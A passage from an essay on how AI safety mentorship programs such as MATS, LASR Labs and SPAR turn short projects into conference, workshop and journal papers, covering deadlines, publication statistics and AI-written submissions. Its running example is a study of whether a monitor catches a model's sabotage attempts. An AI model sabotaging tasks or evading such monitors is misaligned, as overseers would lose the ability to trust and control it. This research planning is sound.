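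Smaller conferences fill some of the gaps. Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, lists July 28 as the deadline for AAAI, a general AI conference, and October 6 for AISTATS, which covers AI and statistics. A project that starts in June has only eight weeks before the AAAI deadline, which is too little time for most. AISTATS is more useful because a team that narrowly misses ICLR gets another 11 days instead of waiting four months for ICML.

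Fellows who start in other seasons have similar gaps. MATS added its first autumn program this year as part of a move to three programs a year, which it says is meant to train more people. Autumn fellows finish seven weeks before the ICML deadline. Winter fellows will finish in April, a little under four weeks before the NeurIPS deadline if that is again May 6. Both groups' papers are due after the main phase ends, so whether fellows can afford to finish them depends on the extension. In SPAR's spring program this year, the NeurIPS deadline instead came ten days before the program ended, when even participants working 20 hours a week had put in only about 225 hours.

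### Planning backwards from a deadline

A team plans backwards from the deadline, subtracting the time each task needs. For ICLR, it might reserve the final two weeks for co-authors' comments and corrections, and so finish a draft by September 11. If writing takes three weeks, the experiments would have to end by August 21. Three weeks is about 120 hours for one person working full-time, close to what Manheim and Rice spent turning their forum posts into papers. If choosing the project takes until June 15, the team has nine and a half weeks for experiments. Any company review has to fit into the same schedule.

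In nine and a half weeks, the team has time for perhaps one failed approach, so it needs an early sign by mid-July that its method works. The fellow's research plan is due at about the same time. If the model still can't carry out the sabotage task reliably by then, nobody can measure how well the monitor catches it. The team can then simplify the task and write a workshop paper, or keep the full question and aim for ICML instead. If it doesn't discover the problem until September, it will probably have to submit whatever it has.

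Planning backwards has a serious drawback when the deadline also determines the research question. The team can test a monitor on a current model in nine weeks, but it would need a year or more to learn whether the monitor still works after a developer has trained several new models. The longer study might be more useful to the company and the nonprofit, but a team that starts with the September deadline would not propose it.

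ICLR's chairs also ask experienced researchers for "your slow science" in their call for papers. They suggest that the kind of project authors would have submitted five years ago may now take only half the time, and they would like people to use the time saved to be more ambitious. They advise first-time authors who aren't completely certain that everything in their paper is correct to keep working and submit next year.

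A professor can follow that advice, but it is much harder for a student who graduates in May or a fellow whose stipend ends in August. Faster tools may also help less than the chairs hope, because competing teams have them too, and a researcher who needs two papers may use the saved time to write the second.

Fellows would face pressure even without a conference deadline. MATS doesn't require a finished paper after 12 weeks, but fellows who want an extension need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS also has reviewers judge the research plan and the poster without knowing whose they are. A fellow with a question that takes a long time to answer has to show by August that it is promising, which favors projects with early results.

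Still, a fellow can show that a project is promising in less time than it takes to find the answer. About 80% of those who apply for the extension get it, so a fellow can reasonably use the summer to build the test and try it on one model, and leave the longer study for the extension. The mentor should raise this possibility in June, before the team has designed everything around September 25. It makes more sense to choose the question first and then look for the earliest deadline that leaves time to answer it properly. Planning backward from a deadline can show that a September paper is unrealistic, but the team must judge separately whether a question with a quick answer is worth asking.

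### Submitting to a journal at any time

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes papers all year, so a team can submit when the work is ready. This helps most when a project finishes just after a conference deadline. Suppose the monitoring team needs 20 weeks and finishes on October 19. ICLR's deadline passed more than three weeks earlier, and ICML's is almost 14 weeks away. If the team submits to TMLR immediately and gets a decision within 28 weeks, it will hear sooner than it would from ICML.

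This is uncertain. The Tokyo Tech student gave a range of 3 to 18 months for journals in general, so the decision could come anywhere between January 2027 and April 2028. A conference can reject the paper, but it announces its decision date in advance. The student in the project may prefer that, especially if a university needs proof of acceptance before a particular day. The mentor can be more relaxed about the wait, since a preprint can share the findings in the meantime.

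ICLR accepts a TMLR paper, like one from NeurIPS or ICML, as evidence that an author is qualified to review. TMLR is archival, so the team can't also send the paper to ICML in January as a backup in case the journal is slow.

TMLR accepts submissions at any time, so a team can easily keep adding experiments. That may improve the paper, but each extra month makes it more likely that the fellow will have moved on. The team should set its own deadline a few weeks before the fellow's funding ends, while the person who ran the experiments is there to check the draft.

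## How do mentorship-program projects become conference papers?

A 12-week program usually ends with a poster and one promising result, and turning that into a conference paper takes several more months. When MATS surveyed fellows from its 2024 extension phase, almost all said they had applied for the extension because they had just started building momentum in the main program and were far from publishable results.

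### From pitch to poster

In MATS's large shared group, the researcher who pitches a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions. Others can join as co-mentors. Smaller groups can work differently. One group, which builds cybersecurity benchmarks, assigns each fellow a direction and leaves the tactics to them. At the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, most fellows work on several projects, so they may learn a great deal without ending up with one result that is clearly theirs to write up.

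In the hypothetical monitoring project, the fellow could use the trial week at the start to check whether the model can carry out the sabotage task and whether it writes down enough of its reasoning for a monitor to read. If either check fails, the fellow can drop the project after losing only a few days, whereas dropping it in week eight would probably mean having no paper.

Fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 program had to write research plans explaining which danger from AI motivated the project, how the research would reduce that danger, and what they would do. Ten former fellows graded the plans out of 100, with 60 points for the first two parts. Conference reviewers care much less about those parts, since they mainly want to know whether a result is new and whether the evidence supports it. A fellow could therefore write an excellent plan and still not know what the paper should compare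 its method with.

Many fellows also reused their plans to apply for money to continue their work. MATS had modeled the plan partly on the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that paid for much early-career safety research.

At the closing symposium that winter, fellows gave ten-minute talks, and the audience graded them on what they had done, why it mattered and how well they presented it. Audiences at these events are mostly safety researchers, who can tell fellows whether the results interest them and what they would try next, but nobody there checks the code. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni, one respondent complained that writing a proposal and preparing a short talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research.

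### The work left after the symposium

Suppose the fellow's August poster reports that the monitor caught 80% of one model's sabotage attempts. A reviewer will ask for a baseline, an existing or simpler method that shows how much the new one adds. Here, the baseline would be a simpler monitor that sees only the model's actions. If it catches 78%, reading the model's reasoning barely helps, and the team needs a different claim. The reviewer will also ask how often the new monitor raises a false alarm, because a monitor could catch all the sabotage by flagging everything.

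The team then has to replicate the result, including on other models and tasks, and write the paper. A few weeks after submitting it, they write a rebuttal, which is their reply to the reviewers.

The fellow who built the experiment is the best person to turn it into a conference paper, but is also the first to run out of funding. MATS fellows who continue into the extension phase are paid to finish. For other fellows' projects, a salaried co-author takes over, the fellow works unpaid in the evenings, or the team stops at a preprint.

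University students can also take the project back to their universities. One respondent to the alumni survey had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was continuing MATS research in the first year of graduate school at Oxford. Continuing the work at a university is one of the more practical advantages of including an academic in a joint project, provided the supervisor agrees. A third alumnus reported some strain with a supervisor after leaving temporarily to do unrelated work.

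Handing a project to a co-author can be hard. Fellows in the 2024 extension asked MATS for more help with storing experimental results and managing shared software. If only the fellow knows which of forty result files produced the graph on the poster, a co-author may find it quicker to rerun everything. The team should organize its results and code before the symposium, while the fellow is still working on the project full-time.

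### What the extension phase adds

The 2024 extension officially ran from April 1 to July 25. To get in, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and, in most cases, a grant from outside MATS. Of the 42 fellows in that cohort who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, 30 received funding. MATS now pays for the extension, so fellows no longer have to secure a separate grant before finishing a paper.

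Fellows described the main program as a "melting pot of ideas" and the extension as when they completed experiments and wrote them up. During the extension, they had more freedom and fewer events to attend, but they also saw less of their mentors, and some felt isolated. Nobody dropped out, but only a third of fellows exceeded their output goals, while a third met them and a third fell short.

The four-month extension in 2024 left little time for peer review. The NeurIPS deadline that year was May 22. This year NeurIPS sent its first reviews 11 weeks after the deadline. On that schedule, the 2024 fellows would have received theirs in early August, after the extension had officially ended. The current extension of 6 to 12 months makes it more likely that a fellow will still have funding when the reviews arrive.

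MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one of a set of analyses from May 2026, groups fellows by the last phase they took part in and counts how many in each group have at least one publication of any kind. This allows a comparison between fellows who stayed and those who left.

| Program | Published, last phase was the main program | Published, last phase was the extension |
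|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Extension fellows were more likely to publish than other fellows in every cohort. Across all four cohorts, 75% of extension fellows had a publication, compared with 59% of the others. In the summer 2024 cohort, the median extension fellow had three publications and the median fellow who left had one.

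The extension can't account for the whole gap. Fellows with a strong result in week ten are more likely to apply, to be recommended and to publish. Some who leave have found a job, which shouldn't count as a failure. Still, the gap is about what one would expect if many projects need a few more paid months, and the fellows' accounts suggest the same.

### Research managers

MATS also assigns each fellow a research manager, who keeps the project moving but usually doesn't direct the science. *About my job*, a description of the role, lists tasks such as preparing fellows for mentor meetings, setting goals for the next week, and commenting on draft plans, posts and papers. It estimates that follow-up work takes about an hour per fellow, unevenly spread. MATS also mentions help with conference submissions.

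MATS adopted research management after a trial in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, a mentor at Anthropic. A staff member met each of Perez's fellows every week, asked how the project was going and what was holding it up, and sent Perez a written report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value of one-on-one check-ins. In the following program, the median fellow estimated that research management had helped them get 10% more done. This estimate is a guess, and the program had no control group, but the arrangement doesn't need a large effect to be worthwhile when a mentor has an hour a week for each fellow.

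Fellows found the managers more useful in the extension than in the main program, mainly because mentors were less involved by then. But MATS concluded that fellows tended to focus on hands-on work and that many would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines. Managers could also have introduced more people to each other. In one case, new fellows were extending a former fellow's research but hadn't been introduced to that fellow, and an early conversation could have saved them several weeks.

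A research manager can notice in June that nobody has planned the baselines, but deciding which baselines a reviewer will accept takes experience in the field. Of the mentors who worked with a research manager in winter 2023–24, 40% suggested that the manager could use more research experience. In a joint project, the academic co-author can usually make that judgment, and will still be there after the program ends and the manager has moved on to the next cohort. Some fellows from the 2024 extension asked MATS to continue research management after it ended, but MATS was unsure that this would be worth the cost.

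### How many papers do the programs produce?

MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 150 co-authored papers in its call for summer 2026 applications. A few months later, it counted 527 alumni and over 200 publications, and by the call that closed in September, it had reached 631 alumni and at least 215 publications. The ratio stayed close to one paper for every three participants throughout.

Fellows at LASR Labs write papers in teams, so a year in which every fellow has a paper still produces only one paper for every three or four fellows. A program where a few prolific people write everything could have the same ratio. A ratio of one paper to three fellows therefore doesn't show what share of fellows produced a paper.

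The ratio also includes fellows who have had no time to publish. Between the second and third of those calls, MATS gained 104 alumni and about 15 publications. Most of the new alumni probably came from the summer program, which had just finished. Of the 87 fellows whose last phase was the winter 2025–26 main program, 12 had a publication by May 2026. MATS warns against comparing such a group with one that has had two years to publish.

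However, selection may make MATS look more effective than it is. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and roughly 120 got offers. In the two most recent cohorts that MATS analyzed, an applicant's existing publication record was the strongest predictor of whether they would publish afterwards. Some of these people would have written papers anyway. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods, and people who enjoyed the program may overstate its effect.

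Programs can also be loose about which papers they credit to a cohort. MATS credits its summer 2024 fellows with contributions to a paper on AI debate that won a best paper award at ICML 2024. ICML takes submissions in the winter, so the paper must have been submitted before the summer program began. The fellows presumably worked on it earlier, so it reflects who MATS admitted as much as what they did there.

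### What mentors predicted, and what happened

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. For 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed (77%), mentors chose a first-author paper at a top conference. These answers were forecasts of ability by people who had chosen the fellows and worked with them for a few weeks, though people still sometimes treat them as results.

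MATS followed up with the extension fellows from that cohort about five months after the extension ended. Half of the 36 responded, and about 75% of them had published a paper, forum post, codebase or other work. MATS also gives a figure of 57%, which it describes in one place as the share of those who published whose work a conference accepted (about 43% of respondents), and in another as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. The first description seems more likely to be right, because 8 of 14 published respondents would be 57%, while no whole number of the 18 respondents would be. MATS doesn't separate main-conference papers from workshop papers, or first authors from other authors.

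By May 2026, more than two years after the program, 33 of the 51 fellows that MATS tracked from that cohort (65%) had a publication of some kind. That is below the mentors' estimate of 77%, which was for a much harder achievement. The mentors were probably too optimistic, but they were asked what fellows could do if they wanted to, and some fellows took jobs or changed direction instead.

A reader who commented on Transformer's article claimed, without giving data, that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference. This looks false for the first four cohorts. In the 2024 survey, 72 alumni (46%) responded, and 68% of them had published alignment research. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%, so fewer than half of the respondents can have had a main-conference paper at that time. The share among all alumni is probably lower, since people with good news are more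 likely to respond. MATS (2026) gives the same warning about a later alumni survey and advises treating its figures as an upper limit.

The claim could be true for recent cohorts, but nothing here establishes it. Most fellows from 2023–24 to summer 2025 have published something, but many of those publications may be workshop papers or preprints. Only 59% of those who left after the main program have any publication, so I would not expect the main-conference share to be above half in every cohort.

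### Records from other programs

LASR Labs has the clearest record, because it knows in advance how many papers to expect. It reports that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted to NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of the program's papers in 2024. It also reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from LASR's spring 2025 cohort. It counts three papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, including one of the few that the conference chose for talks.

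These are good results for 13-week projects by people who are mostly new to the field. But with only about five teams a year, one rejection changes that year's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. LASR also chooses projects that can become papers, which MATS doesn't always do, so a difference in their acceptance rates would partly reflect what each program set out to produce.

SPAR, a much larger program, presented more than 90 projects at its Demo Day in December 2025. It reports that ICML and NeurIPS had accepted projects from earlier rounds but doesn't say how many, and there may have been only a few. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, many mentors and mentees continue working together afterwards, which leads to publications. SPAR participants work part-time, so a lower publication rate than LASR's would be understandable.

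The Anthropic Fellows Program's figure of over 80% is the share of fellows who produced papers. A preprint would qualify, so the figure is more comparable to MATS's count of any publication than to LASR's count of acceptances.

The most useful number for an applicant would be the share of all fellows, including those who left early, who had a main-conference paper within two years of starting. Programs already track alumni closely enough to calculate it.

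### A project that became a paper and one that stayed on the forum

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* began in MATS's summer 2023 program, where Nina Panickssery worked with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. The method changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. Researchers collect pairs of examples in which one shows a behavior, such as flattering the user, and the other doesn't, and they record the model's internal activity on each. They average the differences between the pairs, then add that average to the model's activity while it is answering to strengthen the behavior, or subtract it to weaken the behavior.

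The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, the main conference in natural language processing, about a year after the program. Panickssery joined Anthropic and has since mentored for both SPAR and MATS, according to MATS. The project was well suited to peer review because its effect is easy to measure, there are obvious baselines such as changing the prompt, and anyone can download Llama 2, so other researchers could repeat the work.

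Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had the same mentor in the winter 2022–23 program. MATS describes the output as several LessWrong posts on mechanistic interpretability, including work on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. Hobbhahn had doctoral training in machine learning and needed a first conference paper less than most fellows did. MATS gave him a group of possible co-founders. He says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the program, because founders need to know and trust each other and MATS let them see one another's work before committing to anything.

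MATS chose both people for a page meant to attract applicants, so their careers aren't typical. But AI safety probably wouldn't have been better off if Hobbhahn had spent another six months getting the posts through peer review. A fellow without a doctorate, though, might have needed those six months of work to get an interview.

### Should programs care about papers?

Many people who run or fund these programs think that papers are a by-product. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that safety organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. The shortage makes them extremely selective, which keeps promising people out. If this shortage is the main constraint, the most valuable thing a program can produce is someone who can lead a team in a few years, and one more conference submission matters very little.

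Failed projects can also train people. One mentor from the winter 2023–24 program thought that becoming a good researcher partly takes hours of practice, even if some of those hours go into projects that fail. A program that insists on papers will steer fellows away from projects that might fail and toward safer ones.

MATS has begun to act on this view with its new Residency, which offers experienced researchers 6 to 24 months for ambitious projects. It tells applicants that it values the quality of their work above formal publications, and says many of the strongest candidates have done their best work in confidence or never published it. Residents must still produce a substantial body of work that others can review by the end.

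Junior fellows have career reasons to publish. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, more than 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. Extension fellows worried about whether they had enough research experience to be credible. Of the 18 who answered the later survey, three were unemployed five months after the extension, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did. More papers might not have helped, since there were too few jobs. But one respondent to the alumni survey said that the skills and the workshop paper from MATS had led directly to a job in alignment.

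The programs also consider papers when they choose fellows. MATS (2026) recommends that reviewers continue to score applicants' publication records, because these were its most consistent predictor. It would be odd for a program that selects fellows partly on their papers to tell them that papers don't matter.

Finishing a paper is also part of the training. A fellow who stops at the poster has learned to find an interesting effect but not how often such effects disappear when someone runs a proper baseline, which a future supervisor needs to know. The winter 2023–24 cohort suggests that a program can encourage fellows to finish papers without requiring it. Fewer fellows named publications as an obstacle at the end than at the start, whereas the number had risen during the previous summer's program. MATS thought the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly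 changing direction.

I think a fellow has a strong reason to finish a first paper, and less reason with each one after that. The fellow in the monitoring project should probably stay with the paper through the rebuttal, even if the mentor has lost interest. Someone who has already done that two or three times would often learn and contribute more by posting the result and starting a harder question.

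## What do short projects gain from non-archival workshops?

Many of the successes mentorship programs report are workshop acceptances, including those of all five LASR Labs papers from 2024. Workshops suit short projects because four pages can be enough, outside reviews arrive within about a month, and the authors can still publish the finished study at a main conference. But the reviews are uneven, and there is little evidence on how much an acceptance helps anyone's career.

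### How a workshop reviews and presents a paper

Volunteers organize each workshop after the conference approves their proposal. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals this year. The organizers choose the topic and page limit, decide which papers are eligible, and recruit their own reviewers.

In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues tell organizers to recruit enough reviewers that each paper gets three reviews and nobody reviews more than three papers, so a committee of 40 can handle about 40 papers. *Instructions* comes from a workshop for four-page papers that follows this plan, with just over 40 reviewers.

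Authors may have no chance to reply to reviews. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop, held at ICML 2025, used double-blind review but had no rebuttal phase. Without a rebuttal, a fellow whose program has ended does not have to run more experiments, but also cannot correct a reviewer who misread the paper.

Most researchers with accepted papers present a poster, and a few give talks. Organizers often put the papers on OpenReview, the website that the three big conferences use for submissions and reviews, but this doesn't count as formal publication.

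Workshops also take smaller pieces of research than main conferences. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues) encourages a separate track for "tiny or short" papers, such as a test of one simple idea or a follow-up experiment on someone else's paper. A SPAR participant working ten hours a week could realistically finish such a paper in three months.

### Why authors can submit the same work to a main track

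All three big conferences let authors submit work they have presented at a non-archival workshop. ICML and ICLR ban dual submission but exempt workshops without published proceedings. NeurIPS (2026) permits dual submission to non-archival workshops, and tells reviewers who recognize a paper from a workshop not to say so in their reviews, so that the authors stay anonymous.

The exemption makes sense because workshops are for discussing work in progress. If presenting an early result prevented authors from publishing the finished one, few would bring their best unfinished work. The bans mainly stop authors from publishing the same result twice and using two sets of reviewers. A non-archival workshop still uses reviewers' time, but it doesn't create a second formal publication.

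Some workshops publish proceedings, so a team has to check before submitting. In 2025, BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* offered researchers who study how language models work a choice between a two-page non-archival abstract and an archival paper of up to eight pages. Archival papers would go into the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, and authors could not then publish them elsewhere, including at ICML.

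| Workshop | Eligible work | Length | Can authors still publish it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2026 | Unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS, papers accepted at ICML | 4 or 9 pages in the 2025 edition | Yes, if unpublished |
| Actionable Interpretability, ICML 2025 | Unpublished work; also papers accepted at ICML, without a second peer review | 4 or 8 pages for unpublished work | Yes, if unpublished |
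| BlackboxNLP 2025, archival | Completed, unpublished research | Up to 8 pages | No, once BlackboxNLP has published it |
| BlackboxNLP 2025, non-archival | Work in progress, or papers from other venues | 2 pages | Yes, if unpublished |

Journals can be stricter. Gen2, an ICLR 2026 workshop on AI in genomics, warns authors that some venues restrict work that has already appeared, even at a non-archival event.

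### Workshop first, or both at once

A team can present at a workshop and then use the comments to write a full paper, or it can submit to a workshop and a main track at about the same time. The monitoring team could do either, but using the workshop's comments would mean waiting for ICML.

Suppose the team submits four pages to a NeurIPS workshop on August 29. The organizers have until September 29 to send their decision, which is after the ICLR deadline, so if the team also submits to ICLR, it will probably do so before seeing the workshop reviews. Those reviews can still help, because they may raise objections that ICLR's reviewers will repeat, and the team gets at least four extra weeks to prepare an answer.

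If the team aims for ICML instead, it can use both the reviews and the comments from the poster session in December, about six weeks before the January deadline. A visitor might point out a baseline that none of the authors knew about. This plan is better for a project with one promising result and a lot of missing evidence, as long as someone has time to work on it over the winter.

Submitting a paper to a conference and a workshop at once is common in AI safety too. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* went to ICLR on September 27, 2024, and to a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI 16 days later. When a LessWrong reader asked whether this broke the rules, another replied that it was normal and that researchers sometimes send a paper to several workshops to reach a more specialized audience.

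Zamzmi and colleagues don't want papers from the main NeurIPS conference to appear at NeurIPS workshops as well. A team with the same work under review at both would probably have to withdraw it from the workshop if the main conference accepted it.

The team also can't choose a NeurIPS workshop on June 1, because the conference didn't notify organizers of accepted proposals until July 11. Last year's workshop may not return, either. ICML prefers workshops in their first or second edition to long-running series, and it warns that "AI Safety" alone is too broad a topic to stand out. NeurIPS 2026 has no workshop called Mechanistic Interpretability, although it has two others on interpretability and one on the safety and security of AI agents.

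### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

*Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* invited papers of up to four or eight pages, as well as software, datasets, negative results and explanations of existing work. The organizers saw this first workshop as a sign that academics were starting to accept mechanistic interpretability. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, reports that the second, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people.

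The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has always been easy to enter. In 2025, it welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS and invited anyone who had written a paper in the field to volunteer as a reviewer. Its third edition, at ICML in July 2026, also took papers that ICML had already accepted. The workshop added nothing to these researchers' CVs, but it let them spend a day with people who work on the same questions.

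The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The last increase took only seven months. Some of that increase reflects a growing field, and some is probably due to AI tools that make papers easier to produce. The workshop's chairs didn't try to separate the two causes.

Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (roughly 200), which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase in submissions. Over the same period, the share of papers whose first author had submitted at least one other paper rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six papers.

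This growth makes careful review much harder. In 2026, the chairs rejected 59 submissions before review, which left 742. If each paper got three reviews and each reviewer took three papers, the workshop would have needed 742 reviewers. A solo paper needs as many reviews as a joint one but can supply only one reviewer. A joint project can supply more, since the professor and the nonprofit mentor are probably both qualified to review.

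### AI-written papers

The chairs read hundreds of abstracts for the 2026 edition. Although they are experts in the field, they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims. They suspected that AI had written many of the papers and checked them with Pangram, a commercial detector.

Pangram divides a text into chunks and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated writing. The chairs flagged any chunk that scored above 0.75 and scored each paper by the percentage of its chunks they flagged. They took the method from NeurIPS (2026), which had used it to enforce a rule that people must write most of the text in position papers.

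The NeurIPS tests give some reason to trust Pangram. It flagged fewer than half the chunks in each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed. In a small test on ten passages, it flagged passages that a chatbot had written from a one-sentence plan, but none that a chatbot had only proofread or lightly edited.

But the results depend heavily on chunk size. With Pangram's usual chunks of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the NeurIPS position papers scored at least 90%. With chunks of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. With longer chunks, Pangram detects more AI writing but can also count a whole passage as AI-written when AI wrote only part of it, so a score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote every word.

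The detector also measures only writing style, so it can't show whether an AI agent ran the experiments or whether the authors checked them. A researcher who writes poor English might do excellent work and have a chatbot write the final text, while someone else might carefully rewrite results that an agent invented.

Even so, the scores followed the reviewers' judgments closely. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose as its best, had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Rejected papers and those the chairs turned away before review had the most flagged text. This doesn't prove that AI writing caused the rejections. Authors with weak results may rely on AI more, though reviewers may also mark a paper down because it sounds like a chatbot.

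The chairs ran one automatic screen for abstracts that looked heavily AI-written and another for invented references, and one of them read every flagged paper before deciding whether to reject it. They rejected the 59 papers because the abstract made no sense or the references included egregious fabrications.

Invented references are easier to prove than AI writing because anyone can look for the cited paper. GPTZero, another detection company, told Fortune (2026) that about half of the NeurIPS papers in which it found invented citations also looked AI-generated or showed heavy AI use. A joint project should check every reference before submitting, particularly if an agent drafted the literature review and the fellow who supervised it has since left.

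Workshops have different policies on AI-written papers. *Instructions* prohibits them but allows AI help with editing and code, and Araujo and colleagues set a similar rule for ICLR's tiny and short papers. For 2027, ICLR will let workshops accept papers with AI as a primary author if their proposals said they would, and it will give organizers tools for flagging AI-generated papers and reviews.

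As another remedy, the workshop's chairs suggest publishing every submission after review, including the rejected ones, with its authors' names. ICLR's main track already does this. People might be more careful if anyone could look up their rejected papers. But this would probably work better on professors than on students with no reputation to lose. It might also scare off beginners with honest but unfinished work, and workshops are partly meant for them.

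### AI-written reviews

Reviewers use AI too. In 2024, almost every review at the workshop looked human-written. In 2026, Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews and all of the text in 17% of them.

Reviews are harder to judge than papers because many are only a few chunks long, so one borderline chunk can change the result a lot. It is also hard to tell a review that AI generated from one in which a person judged the paper and asked a chatbot to improve the wording. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on about 50,000 reviews with different mixtures of human and AI work and reached the conclusion in its title. Li, Duarte and Li (2026), in *PeerReveal*, built a detector to make this distinction. It scored 82.4% on a measure that weights each type of review equally, up from 70.5%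 before extra training, but it still makes many mistakes.

Some of the 17% may therefore reflect real human judgment. The workshop doesn't look unusual, either. Pangram put the share of AI-generated reviews at ICLR at 21%, and *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 20% for ICLR in 2025. A team that skips the workshop for a main conference may not get more careful reviews.

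AI-written papers also received higher recommendation scores in AI-written reviews than in human ones. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received both a review that looked fully AI-written and one that looked fully human. On average, the scores in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher. With only 24 papers, the exact difference is uncertain, and people who use a chatbot to write their reviews may be less demanding anyway. Still, one enthusiastic review isn't good evidence that a result is right.

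### Posters and travel

ICML gave the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in Seoul room for roughly 200 posters, about a quarter of the submissions. The chairs accepted some good papers as virtual posters rather than reject them for lack of space. A virtual poster counts as an acceptance, but its authors miss most of the chance conversations that make a workshop useful.

Even authors with a place at a workshop may be unable to travel to it. ICML doesn't pay for workshop speakers' travel, and it gives each workshop five free registrations, which usually go to the main speakers. Each NeurIPS workshop is held in person in only one of the conference's three cities. If the workshop that best fits the monitoring paper is in Sydney, someone has to pay for a long flight to present a four-page paper for one afternoon.

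The student might get the money to attend from a supervisor's grant, and the mentor might get it from the nonprofit. The fellow has the most to gain from meeting possible employers but may have nobody to ask, because the fellow's program ended in August. The team should settle funding before it submits. ICLR workshops have to announce decisions by late February, partly so that authors can apply for financial help or a visa letter. Araujo and colleagues also suggest that organizers display posters for authors who can't travel, or put their recorded talks online.

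### What an acceptance is worth

A student who submits a workshop paper gains mainly from the reviews and from having to finish a first draft by August. An acceptance may also help someone applying to graduate school who has no other papers, but there is no good data on admissions. A workshop paper can't replace a main-conference paper. Most thesis committees can presumably tell the difference, and ICLR doesn't count workshop papers when it decides whether an author is qualified to review.

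Some students clearly believe conference papers help. According to Futurism, Algoverse charges high school and college students $3,325 for a 12-week online research course in which they are expected to submit work to AI conferences. Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS 2025 had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students. People often use "accepted to NeurIPS" for workshops as well as the main track, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of how selective the review was.

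The course's founder, Kevin Zhu, claims to have published 113 papers in a year. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, objected that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers in that time. Responding to similar criticism on LessWrong, Zhu said that the fees pay for mentoring and computing, and that many students have no realistic way into a university lab. He also pointed out that Algoverse's AI safety fellowship is a separate program, which donors fund and participants attend for free.

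Students outside well-known universities need a way into the field, and workshops are one of the few that don't depend on whom they know. But the more people have a workshop paper, the less an employer can learn from seeing one. A fellow should label a workshop paper as one on a CV, because a hiring manager who discovers the omission will wonder what else the CV leaves out.

The fellow in a joint project probably gains the most. NeurIPS workshop decisions arrive about a month after the summer program ends, when many fellows are looking for work, while ICLR's don't arrive until December. One MATS alumnus credited a job in alignment partly to a workshop paper, though this is a single case. An employer will learn more from reading the paper or talking to the mentor than from the acceptance, which matters most when the employer has 200 applications and is deciding which ones to read.

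Funders may be less impressed by workshop papers. When AI Safety Camp, another training program, was raising money, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that neither of the two papers the program had listed since 2022 had reached a top conference. One was in a NeurIPS workshop and the other in what the critic called a second-tier journal. A program that wants to use papers to prove its value to donors will probably need some in the main track.

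Workshop papers do sometimes reach a main conference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which came out of an earlier AI Safety Camp project, was a poster at an ICML workshop and also a paper in ICML's main proceedings. It studied AI agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. One success doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the workshop helped. The programs could find out by following all their workshop papers for two years, including abandoned ones.

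The nonprofit mentor gains little from the acceptance itself. It won't persuade a government official who has never heard of the workshop, and the mentor could have published the findings online three months before the December meeting. The mentor gains more from a few hours beside a poster, where they might meet an academic who knows the older literature or a student worth hiring, neither of whom may read the Alignment Forum. If the team can afford only one ticket, though, the fellow should probably get it.

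## Can a team post its results publicly while the paper is under blind review?

The nonprofit mentor in the monitoring project wants to post the results in early September and doesn't have to wait for ICLR's decisions in December. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let authors keep a named version online while reviewers judge the anonymous one, but they differ in what authors may say about the public version. None of them mentions forum posts, so a team has to work out how rules written for preprints apply to LessWrong.

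### What each conference allows

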